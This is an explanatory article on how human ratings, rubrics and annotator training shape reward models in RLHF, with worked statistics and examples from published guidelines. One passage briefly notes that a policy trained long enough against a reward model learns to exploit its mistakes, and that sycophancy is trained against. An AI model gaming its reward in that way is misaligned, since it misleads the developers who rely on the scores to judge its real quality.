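# Evaluator calibration and rubric design in human feedback: how scoring criteria shape what reward models learn

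## How human ratings train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A company shows people several answers to the same question, asks which is best, and uses their choices to train the model to give answers like the ones they chose. OpenAI described what became the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind its InstructGPT models. RLHF became widely known when ChatGPT appeared later that year.

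Developers use human ratings because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer. People can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this among the main reasons that RLHF works. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, where a program can often check the result, developers also reward models directly for correct answers.

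Annotators, mostly contractors, judge the answers. A reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model, called the policy, then trains to earn high scores from the reward model.

### From a question to a stored label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the moon has phases, and it produces two answers. Answer A is three friendly paragraphs that wrongly attribute the phases to the Earth's shadow, which actually causes lunar eclipses. Answer B correctly explains in two dry sentences that the sun always lights half of the moon, and that we see more or less of the lit half as the moon circles the Earth.

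Before an annotator sees either answer, somebody has to write the rating instructions, which explain which criteria count (qualities such as helpfulness or accuracy) and what to do when they conflict. They conflict here because A is warmer but B is true. According to Lambert, the company that buys the data and the vendor that supplies the annotators agree on these instructions in long documents full of corner cases and priorities. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists other choices they have to make: who should annotate, how many annotators to use, what form their responses should take, how to check the responses, and whether to average out disagreement or preserve it. Technical reports often give only part of the reasoning behind these choices, or none.

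In a comparison, the annotator then reads both answers and picks the better one. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is quicker because a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. In other projects, annotators rate how strong their preference is on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A scale with an even number of steps rules out ties.

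Most teams keep only two fields from an annotator's response, the chosen answer and the rejected one, and discard the strength of the preference. Meta used preference strength for its Llama 2 models, requiring a larger gap in reward where annotators saw a larger gap in quality, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the models grew. The label also omits the reason for the choice, so an annotator who chose A for its tone and one who chose A because they believed it was accurate leave identical records. Lambert notes that "chosen" means only that an answer was better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

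### A reward model that learns from comparisons

The reward model usually begins as a copy of the language model. Developers take off the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number for the prompt and answer together. Call the numbers for the two moon answers rA and rB. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns them into a probability:

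P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

The formula assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, which is a positive number, and that A wins with a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the version above. If the scores are equal, A wins 50% of the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time, rising to about 88% for a gap of 2 and about 95% for a gap of 3.

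Training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. For each stored pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer. If the annotator chose A and the model scores A one point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If the model scores B one point higher, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is larger. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book on the kind of model behind many image generators, uses the same formula and describes how the model's win probabilities move until they match the rates at which people in the data chose each answer. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting score gap between A and B is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

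The gap between two answers' reward scores reflects how consistently people prefer one over the other. The size of the difference in quality affects the gap only through the number of people who notice it. A clumsy sentence that every annotator spots can produce a wider gap than a dangerous error that half of them miss.

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2*, a data set of rated answers from the chip maker NVIDIA, that a score of 4 on one prompt need not indicate a better answer than a score of 2 on another, because training never compares answers to different prompts. OpenAI shifted its scores so that answers written by its annotators averaged zero, which fixes the overall level but does not remove any offsets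 between prompts.

### A reward model that learns from scores

Annotators can instead give numerical scores. For HelpSteer2, they scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model predicts a score for each criterion, and the penalty is the squared difference between its prediction and the annotators' score. If the annotators gave a 1 for correctness, the penalty is 4 for predicting 3 and 1 for predicting 2.

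Reinforcement learning still needs a single reward, which Wang and colleagues computed as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They picked the weights that best separated chosen from rejected answers on a public test of reward models. If both moon answers score 3 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence, but A scores 1 for correctness and B scores 4, the rewards are 4.55 for A and 6.95 for B.

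The reward model therefore learns the criteria separately, whereas a comparison would have combined them into one choice. Wang and colleagues argue that this also helps with length bias. Longer answers tend to win comparisons, so a model trained on comparisons can learn to treat length as quality, whereas a model that predicts verbosity separately has a way to distinguish the two. Their best reward model topped a public ranking in June 2024, but its rivals had different training data and base models, so one cannot tell from the ranking how much of the lead came from using scores.

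Scoring answers also requires more of annotators than comparing them does. If one annotator marks every answer a point lower than a colleague does, both still rank the answers in the same order, so comparisons would not show the difference. But when a reward model is trained on scores, the lower marks become part of its training target.

### From the reward model to the policy

At this point the annotators' work is over. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the InstructGPT paper, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from each reward:

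reward = r(prompt, answer) - β × log(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting model)

The penalty grows as the policy becomes more likely to give an answer than the starting model was, and the constant β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough will produce answers that it overrates. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the process.

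Some developers use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the stored pairs. The labels matter just as much with this method. If annotators keep choosing answers with a particular feature, the policy will write more answers with that feature.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check labels by giving the same items to two annotators and seeing whether they agree. Percent agreement is the share of items on which both give the same verdict, and it was about 73% for the annotators who produced the InstructGPT training data. Percent agreement alone overstates how reliable the labels are, because two annotators who chose between two answers by coin toss would still agree half the time.

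Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) illustrates chance agreement with loaded dice. Each annotator throws a die whose odds match how often that annotator uses each category. The value depends heavily on those odds. For example, two annotators might judge 100 comparisons and agree on 80.

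| | Each picks A half the time | Each picks A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 | 70 |
| Both pick B | 40 | 10 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| Kappa | (0.80 - 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 | (0.80 - 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375 |

The lower value in the right-hand column reflects some real disagreement, since at least one annotator picked B on 30 of those comparisons but both picked it on only 10. Still, Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, warn that kappa can misrepresent agreement when one category dominates. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against comparing kappa values across studies for much the same reason.

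With comparisons, kappa also depends on how the two responses are labeled. If A always stands for the newer of two models, the kappa is 0.375. If the labels are shuffled at random for each pair, the same judgments give a kappa of about 0.60, because each annotator picks "A" about half the time. Which figure is fairer depends on whether a shared preference for the newer model should count as chance.

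Plain kappa is poorly suited to scores on a scale because it treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 0 and 4. Quadratic-weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. It divides the distance between the two scores by the largest possible distance, then squares the result. On a scale from 0 to 4, a one-point difference has a weight of 1/16, two points 1/4, three points 9/16 and four points 1. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

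Plain and quadratic-weighted kappa can give quite different values for the same ratings. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two experts classified 33 recordings of babies' heartbeats during labour as normal, suspicious or pathological. They agreed on 23 and differed by one category on the other ten, which gives a plain kappa of 0.55 and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.77. Wang and colleagues report the weighted form for HelpSteer2, which suits ordered scores, but their values are not directly comparable with a plain kappa from another data set.

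### Reliability, validity and calibration

Agreement statistics help assess reliability, which is whether repeated judgments of the same item agree, either between two annotators or when the same annotator scores it again a week later. Vanbelle and colleagues define reliability more strictly, as how well a measurement distinguishes between items. By that definition, reliability can be low even when annotators stay within a point of each other, if nearly all the answers deserve the same score. Validity is whether the judgment measures the criterion it names.

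Annotators can agree with each other, and with their own earlier ratings, and still produce a false label. In the moon example, two annotators are asked which answer is more accurate. Both half-remember something about the Earth's shadow from school and wrongly choose A, and both choose it again a week later.

Annotators can also make no factual mistakes and still consistently judge something other than what the developer intended. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each may give the same verdict every time and pass any test of consistency. To find the problem, a developer has to compare how different groups of annotators respond to the same items, or ask them what they took the word to mean.

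"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. Annotator calibration means getting annotators to apply the same standard, so that a 3 from one person means the same as a 3 from another. Wang and colleagues use the word roughly this way when they have annotators rate two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a clearly better answer gets a clearly higher score. Probability calibration means that predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Among all the pairs where a reward model gives the first answer a 73% chance of winning, people should choose that answer about 73% of the time.

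A reward model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when its annotators don't apply the rubric correctly. If 90% of annotators pick the answer that the rubric ranks lower, a model that predicts 90% for that answer is perfectly calibrated in the probability sense, and it will reward that answer.

### What the pipeline assumes

Ghafouri and colleagues set out three assumptions behind the standard pipeline: that each annotator holds a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They think the pipeline works reasonably well when annotators understand what they are judging in the same way, have stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Disagreement is then mostly random error, which averaging removes.

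Each assumption can fail separately. An annotator who sees two near-identical greetings may have no preference but must still click on one. An annotator who does have a preference may change it depending on the order or wording in which the task presents the answers. On aggregation, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) questions what the pooled label measures when several answers to a prompt are acceptable.

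Most of the debate has been about how to aggregate preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the first two assumptions should be examined first, since there is little point in refining aggregation before finding out whether the responses are preferences. Part of their case comes from opinion surveys, including a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political question at different times barely correlated. They concede that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than answering such a question. The assumptions probably hold when the annotator can see that one answer is clearly better. But an annotator who cannot tell which of the two answers about the moon is true will still choose one, probably by tone.

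## What rating instructions tell annotators to value

A developer who foresees this problem can address it in the rating instructions, for example by requiring annotators to look up any fact they are unsure of, tick a box when they cannot verify it, or skip questions outside their knowledge. Without such instructions, annotators may well rate answers by their tone.

Published instructions run from a sentence or two to many pages. A full set names and defines the criteria, describes what earns each score, and gives worked examples. It also explains how to weigh the criteria against each other, how to record a verdict, and when to skip an item. Many developers leave some of this out, so annotators fill the gaps themselves, and two careful annotators can fill them differently.

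### Early instructions

Anthropic deliberately gave loose instructions to the crowdworkers who produced the data it published in 2022. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it did tell them that lying isn't helpful. As Bai and colleagues describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

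Separating the two kinds of conversation meant workers didn't have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. But in helpfulness conversations, they still had to weigh all the qualities that "helpfulness" might include.

OpenAI defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" for the InstructGPT annotators. A helpful response follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful response contains accurate information and does not mislead. A harmless response does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property or the environment. Annotators also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it gave harmful advice.

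OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, because that was what it really cared about. It explained that doing the same in training would have required difficult design decisions, which it left for later.

The evaluation instructions also made an exception for answers that were much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. Annotators were told to prefer these unless the question concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical advice, legal advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This rule gives annotators more guidance on trade-offs than most get, but they still have to decide what counts as "much more"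 helpful.

At the other extreme, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford project for testing RLHF methods cheaply with simulated annotators, also asked people to compare responses by their own preference. Only the annotator knows what they prefer, so nobody can misapply this instruction, and a developer has no grounds for correcting an annotator who always prefers the longer answer.

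### Personal judgment or one standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) calls these two approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Annotators following descriptive instructions are encouraged to give their own view, while those following prescriptive instructions are expected to set it aside and apply the developer's. The paper is about labeling text in general, with hate speech as its main example, but the distinction also applies to rating chatbot answers.

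Descriptive instructions suit a developer who wants to find out what people think. If 40% of annotators find a joke offensive, that percentage is the result. The developer needs annotators who resemble the people whose views matter, and should keep the annotators' disagreement in the data because it is part of what the project is measuring.

Prescriptive instructions suit a developer who wants a model to behave in one specified way, such as a company training a system to enforce its content policy. Disagreement then means that someone made a mistake or the instructions have a gap, and the developer can fix either. In an experiment on hate speech, Röttger and co-authors found much higher agreement among annotators who applied a fixed definition than among those who gave their own view. This is the expected result if the definition works as intended, but it doesn't show that the definition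 is correct.

The main objection to prescriptive instructions is that a few people at a company choose a standard that shapes answers for millions of users. But if the company publishes the standard, outsiders can read and dispute it. They can't do that with the private preferences of several hundred contractors, which shape the model just as much.

Röttger and co-authors recommend that anyone collecting labels choose one approach deliberately and state which one they chose. A lot of preference data falls in between. When a developer asks for the more "helpful" answer without defining the word, annotators give their own views, and the developer then often pools their choices as if everyone had applied the same standard. But a single set of instructions can reasonably use one approach for some criteria and the other for the rest. The case for a shared standard is strong when annotators judge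 whether a drug dose is correct, and much weaker when they judge which of two birthday poems is more charming.

### A description for every score

The HelpSteer2 guidelines are a detailed example of the prescriptive kind. Annotators score each response from 0 to 4 on the five criteria introduced in Section 1. Wang and colleagues wrote a description for every score on every criterion. These descriptions, called anchors, are meant to keep scores consistent between annotators. The anchors for helpfulness and correctness, slightly condensed, are as follows.

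| Score | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Extremely helpful, completely in the spirit of the request | Completely accurate, no necessary details missing |
| 3 | Mostly helpful, some room for improvement | Mostly accurate, a little missing, nothing misleading or invented |
| 2 | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal in some way | Mixes correct and incorrect information, may omit details or mislead |
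| 1 | Borderline unhelpful, but usable in a small way | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete |
| 0 | Not useful at all | Completely wrong, or does not attempt the task |

The correctness criterion covers both accuracy and completeness, so an answer that leaves out a lot and an answer that contains a falsehood can both score a 2. Annotators also tick boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information and missing key information, which would distinguish the two answers, but the reward model learns to predict only the scores.

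The helpfulness anchors do not mention facts, so annotators have to decide how much a false statement, which already lowers the correctness score, should also lower the helpfulness score.

For complexity and verbosity, neither end of the scale is better. A complexity score of 0 means that a child could understand the answer, a 2 means that someone with a high school education probably could, and a 4 means that an expert could have written it. Verbosity is relative to the question, so two answers of the same length can get different scores. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct even if it is wrong, while "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose.

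Annotators also rate each answer pass or fail on safety. An answer fails if it contains harmful or illegal content, stereotypes or a single curse word.

Worked examples show annotators how to apply the anchors. In one, the prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 3, although both get full marks for correctness. The example gives no reasons for the scores, so annotators have to guess whether the second answer lost a point for being longer or for not saying yes or no.

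In another example, the user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One answer is a long list of sensible suggestions that breaks off mid-word, and it gets a 3 for both helpfulness and correctness. The other says that eczema may be a sign of a tainted soul and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. It gets a 0 for correctness and fails on safety, but it gets a 3 for coherence because it is easy to follow. This example is useful because annotators might otherwise mark a terrible answer down on everything.

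Even these careful guidelines are inconsistent about false premises. In the overview, one of the boxes under correctness is for an answer that fails to address a false premise in the prompt. In the detailed version, the box is for an instruction based on a false premise. If a user asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school and the answer points out that he didn't, the annotator should leave the box empty according to the overview but tick it according to the detailed version.

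Other gaps appeared only once people started rating. Wang and colleagues had to clarify with their vendor whether annotators should consider earlier turns of the conversation when rating coherence, and how to judge helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Agreement between annotators rose after these clarifications and other improvements to the process.

### Skipping an item or admitting doubt

HelpSteer2 annotators flagged and skipped prompts that contained personal information, needed fluency in another language, required real coding ability, or asked about the chatbot's own identity or license. The language and coding exclusions reflect the limits of the workforce, since NVIDIA had hired English speakers in the United States who were not programmers. A skip rule like this keeps guesses out of the data, but it also leaves the reward model with no examples of the skipped kinds of prompts.

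For everything else, annotators recorded how confident they were in their correctness score. The options were "very confident", "somewhat confident" and "not confident/unsure". The last was reserved for cases where they could not verify key information, and even then they had to give a score.

When a prompt needs internet access that the model may not have had, the guidelines also tell annotators to rate an answer that declines for lack of access above one that makes up facts. Without this rule, an annotator might well reward the invented answer because it at least looks like an attempt.

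### Comparisons and special rules for code and languages

NVIDIA's next data set, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), returned to comparisons. Annotators rate each pair of responses on a scale from -3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with "better" and "slightly better" in between on each side. The scale has no zero for a tie, but annotators can mark that neither response is valid.

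Annotators also justified each choice in 10 to 50 words, which recorded reasons that a comparison alone would not. They could search the internet to check claims but could not use language models.

The guidelines added criteria for particular kinds of work. For code, annotators considered whether the comments made it readable and whether it followed an established coding style. For prompts in languages other than English, they penalized answers in the wrong language, usually any language other than the prompt's. With only a general definition of helpfulness, annotators would judge these cases differently. Some, for example, would not penalize an accurate and complete English reply to a Korean question.

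The groups of annotators used the shared scale differently. Ratings for general, scientific and coding prompts clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while ratings for multilingual prompts clustered around no difference. The multilingual annotators worked for a different vendor, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor for the other prompts may have inadvertently trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses were closer in quality. Both explanations could be true, and the ratings alone are not enough to distinguish them. This matters when training a reward model on the strength of preferences, because one vendor's annotators might choose "better" where another's would choose "slightly better".

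Cheems, a 2025 project on reward models for Chinese, gives annotators different instructions for different types of prompt. This makes sense because a request for a poem and a tax question call for different qualities in an answer. However, annotators have more to learn, and they may disagree about which type a prompt belongs to before reading any answers.

### Who sets the weights

Other instructions name several dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, and then ask for one overall verdict without saying how much each should count. The list reminds annotators to look beyond their first impression. But even when two annotators consider every dimension, one may treat a factual error as disqualifying and the other may treat it as minor.

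Someone always decides how much weight each criterion gets. OpenAI sets the weights partly in its evaluation instructions for InstructGPT, through the order of priority and its exception. AlpacaFarm's instructions leave the weights to each annotator. HelpSteer2's annotators score the criteria separately, and the developer then sets the weights in the formula that combines the scores. The developer can later change the weights without paying for new ratings, provided that the scores really are separate judgments.

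### Current practice at OpenAI

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) made some of OpenAI's criteria public in September 2026. It reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. According to internal documents, they train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and to stop describing itself as if it were human.

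Other outlets relayed more details from the investigation. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, annotators summarize what the user was trying to do, then critique several versions of the reply and rate them from 1 to 7. OpenAI wants restrained, professional language, with fewer emojis and less "AI-speak". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that annotators check whether the reply answers the question and whether it is patronizing. It also gives examples of the rule about human-like claims, under which ChatGPT may say "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

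Most of these criteria concern the manner of a reply. Tom's Hardware reports that Project Lily does not grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, and infers that at least one other team probably grades it. If the report is right, a polite and restrained reply with a subtle error could earn a 7. How much this matters for ChatGPT depends on whether OpenAI combines the scores with a separate fact check.

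One anonymous annotator on the project said that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict one another. The outlets that repeat this claim all took it from the same investigation, so it rests on one person's account. It is plausible, though, because OpenAI also revised its instructions during the InstructGPT project, and NVIDIA clarified its own while people were rating.

Revising the guidelines fixes gaps, but scores from before and after a revision reflect different standards. If OpenAI tells annotators in May to take two points off for emojis, a reply with emojis that earned a 6 in April would earn a 4. Unless someone records which version applied, the reward model trains on both scores as if they meant the same thing. Revisions also have to reach many annotators. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited by Cox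 (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

### One medical question under three sets of instructions

Suppose someone with a fever asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. Answer A is thorough. It says that most adults can, gives the usual doses and daily limits, and warns people with stomach ulcers or kidney disease to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen. It also makes a small error by saying that doses of paracetamol can be three hours apart, when the minimum is four. Answer B is short and entirely correct. It says that most adults can take both and should follow the instructions on each packet.

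An annotator following AlpacaFarm's instructions could choose either. Many people would not notice the error, and someone who did might still prefer A for its warnings.

Under OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT, an annotator who notices the error should choose B, because truthfulness comes before helpfulness and the exception for a much more helpful answer does not cover medical advice. If the same annotator had been labeling training data for OpenAI, they would probably have chosen A, because helpfulness came first in that task.

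With HelpSteer2, the result depends on how annotators read the correctness anchors. A strict reader gives A a 2, because the description of a 3 rules out misleading information. A lenient reader gives it a 3, because it is "mostly accurate". B gets a 4 if the annotator thinks nothing necessary is missing, and a 3 if they think it should have mentioned ulcers. If A scores 4 for helpfulness and B scores 3, and both score 4 for coherence, the formula from section 1 gives these rewards.

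| How annotators see the answers | Correctness of A | Correctness of B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They miss the error | 4 | 4 | 7.60 | 6.95 |
| Error is minor, B is complete | 3 | 4 | 6.80 | 6.95 |
| Error is minor, B is incomplete | 3 | 3 | 6.80 | 6.15 |
| Error is misleading, B is complete | 2 | 4 | 6.00 | 6.95 |
| Error is misleading, B is incomplete | 2 | 3 | 6.00 | 6.15 |

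A wins in the first row because the annotators overlooked a mistake. It also wins in the third row, where they noticed the mistake and gave both answers scores that the written descriptions could justify.

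## Screening annotators and training them to a shared standard

An annotator can use the same written descriptions to justify either a 2 or a 3 for the ibuprofen answer. Longer instructions would help only with cases their writers anticipated. Developers therefore also screen annotators and train them to interpret the instructions the same way before any of their ratings count.

The full process has six steps, though most projects skip some. The developer, or a vendor working for it, recruits people with suitable skills and gives them a qualification test. Those who pass take a course on the instructions, then rate practice items and see how their ratings compare with the expected ones. They discuss the items they disagreed on, and the developer admits the people whose ratings are close enough to its own.

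### Recruiting people who can judge the answers

NVIDIA set higher entry requirements for the specialist parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge answers about science and engineering, work experience as a software engineer to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge multilingual answers. In total, Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions.

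Recruitment matters because a short course can teach annotators what "accurate" means, but it can't teach them the subject. Someone who believes the Earth's shadow causes the moon's phases can understand the definition and still pick the wrong answer. Degrees are only a rough guide to whether annotators know the subject, since a chemist who rates science answers will also see questions about astronomy.

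In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 annotators compared long reports that AI systems had written after searching for information. All of them had at least a master's degree and had shown in an interview that they could read long analytical texts critically in both Chinese and English. They could flag an item as outside their expertise, and it then went to someone else.

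### Qualification tests

A qualification test asks applicants to rate items whose answers the developer has already decided. For the test in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), the five student authors compared the same pairs of responses and kept the 25 pairs on which most of them agreed. They then selected the 16 applicants whose answers matched theirs most often.

The round selected annotators but gave them very little training. Their pay included 50 cents for two minutes of reading the guidelines, which contained a few worked examples. The test therefore mostly measured how applicants already judged responses.

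Using only pairs that most of the authors agreed on makes the test fairer, because a wrong answer is harder to defend. But it also removes many of the difficult cases, where annotators are most likely to differ during the real work. A majority of five can also be as narrow as three to two, so two of the authors would have failed that item.

Lv and colleagues agreed on the labels for their 20 practice pairs after long discussion. Applicants had to match at least 80% of these labels, then go through their answers with the lead annotator. If every applicant is poor, a fixed pass mark like this one admits almost nobody, whereas AlpacaFarm's ranking still admits the best 16.

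However, short tests are noisy. The table gives the chance of matching at least 16 of 20 labels, assuming all the pairs are equally hard.

| How often the applicant would match the labels in the long run | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

The test reliably keeps out people who guess, but it rejects more than a third of applicants who are exactly at the required standard and admits about a quarter of those who would match only 70% of the labels. A 100-pair test with the same pass mark would admit only about 2% of the 70% group, but it would take much longer. Lv and colleagues wanted annotators to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, so a 20-pair test takes three to five hours and a 100-pair test would take at least 17.

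Even a noisy screening test can raise agreement substantially without teaching annotators anything. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 40 would match the labels 90% of the time and 60 would match them 60% of the time, for an average of 72%. About 38 people from the stronger group and three from the weaker one would pass a 20-pair test, and the average among those who passed would be about 88%.

It is difficult to tell from most annotation projects whether training works. If a developer screens applicants, trains them and then reports good agreement, the screening alone might explain it. Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference to strict recruitment, the removal of annotators who performed badly, and the filtering of unusual ratings afterwards, but they do not separate the effects of the three. NVIDIA's original HelpSteer data set, from 2023, has a similar problem,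 because its annotators took a training course and did trial assignments, and only those who passed could join.

### Practice rounds and calibration sessions

Industrial psychologists have studied frame-of-reference training since the 1980s, mainly for managers who rate employees. It teaches a shared standard through scored examples. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, the trainer reads the definition of each criterion and describes behavior that would earn a high, middling or low score. The trainees watch a recording of somebody at work and score that person's performance. They compare their scores as a group before the trainer gives the target score for each criterion and explains it.

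The ibuprofen answer from the previous section could serve as a practice item. Suppose three trainees score it 4, 3 and 2 for correctness. The first missed the mistake about the time between paracetamol doses, the second noticed it but thought it was minor, and the third thought it was misleading. The trainer explains that the target is 2, because somebody who followed the advice could take doses too close together. The first trainee learns to check dosages, and the second learns that a small numerical error can make a whole answer misleading. If the trainer had told them only that their scores were wrong, they might have decided to be stricter about everything.

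Discussion can also expose problems in the instructions. If half the annotators give a 3 for good reasons, the developer should probably rewrite the description of a 3 instead of correcting them.

In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) used a joint session of this kind. Their four annotators, all graduate students with experience in data visualization, compared AI-generated charts and the accompanying written insights on criteria that included plausibility, unexpectedness and usefulness for making decisions. The annotators looked through each data set and some examples, then reviewed a pilot set together and discussed what each criterion meant. Unexpectedness is an obvious criterion to discuss, since what surprises readers depends on what they already know.

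Gan and colleagues say the session improved reliability, but they report no measurement from before it. Afterwards, the annotators' rankings matched moderately well. Kendall's W, which measures how similar several people's rankings are, ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 across six sets of reports. Identical rankings would give 1, and four people ranking at random would average 0.25. The reported values correspond to an average correlation of roughly 0.35 to 0.53 between pairs of annotators.

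Group discussion can lead annotators to agree on a wrong answer. For example, if a confident member misremembers why the moon has phases, the others may defer. A trainer who has checked the target score beforehand reduces this risk, because the group doesn't have to rely only on its own knowledge.

Lv and colleagues also trained annotators to follow a set reading procedure. Annotators wrote down what the question required before opening the reports. They then read both reports in full without comparing them, and finally compared them on each criterion. The guidelines warned them not to reward a report simply for being longer, having more headings or citing more sources, which are probably the features that someone skimming two long reports would notice first.

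### Evidence from workplace ratings

The largest body of evidence on rater training comes from performance appraisal. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled studies of four methods: frame-of-reference training, error training (which warns raters about common mistakes), training focused on the criteria, and training focused on observing behavior carefully. The review examined their effects on rating accuracy, observation accuracy, leniency and the halo effect, which is the tendency of an overall impression to pull the scores on separate criteria together.

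Error training made the mistakes it targeted less common but had almost no effect on accuracy. This can happen because a manager who learns that giving an employee the same score on every criterion looks suspicious can spread the scores out without judging any criterion more accurately. Developers who only warn annotators about length bias or leniency could get the same result.

Frame-of-reference training has done better. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the earlier review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that it improves accuracy. This finding is probably the best reason to expect that scored examples with explanations will also help annotators of chatbot answers.

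Researchers usually measure accuracy in these studies by comparing trainees' scores with scores that experts agreed on. Because the training teaches the experts' standard, the results show that people can learn a standard but cannot show that the experts were right. This is still useful to a developer who has a good standard.

Studies of frame-of-reference training have used weak control groups, according to *Rater training*, an experiment that tested the parts of this training separately. Repeated practice at rating improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. The instructional content increased agreement between raters but not their accuracy. If this holds for judging model answers, a developer with two hours for training should spend most of them on practice with feedback.

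Frame-of-reference training does not always produce a measurable benefit. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to this training or to no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect on the assessment tools. A trial of that size could easily miss a moderate benefit. Surgeons may also already share a fairly clear idea of a good knot, which would leave less for training to add.

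None of these studies involved judging text. Marking essays is closer to judging chatbot answers, but far less research has tested training for essay raters, as Raczynski (2014) notes in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*.

### An experiment with machine-generated text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested evaluator training on text from a language model. Their evaluators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each read five passages (stories, local news articles or recipes) and judged whether a person or GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had written each one, on a scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

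A first group of 390 people did this without training and was right 49.9% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. Clark and colleagues then recruited another 1,170 people and gave each of them one of three short trainings:

- Instructions told people to look for repetition and factual problems, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style.
- Examples gave people three practice passages to judge, then showed them the right answers with explanations.
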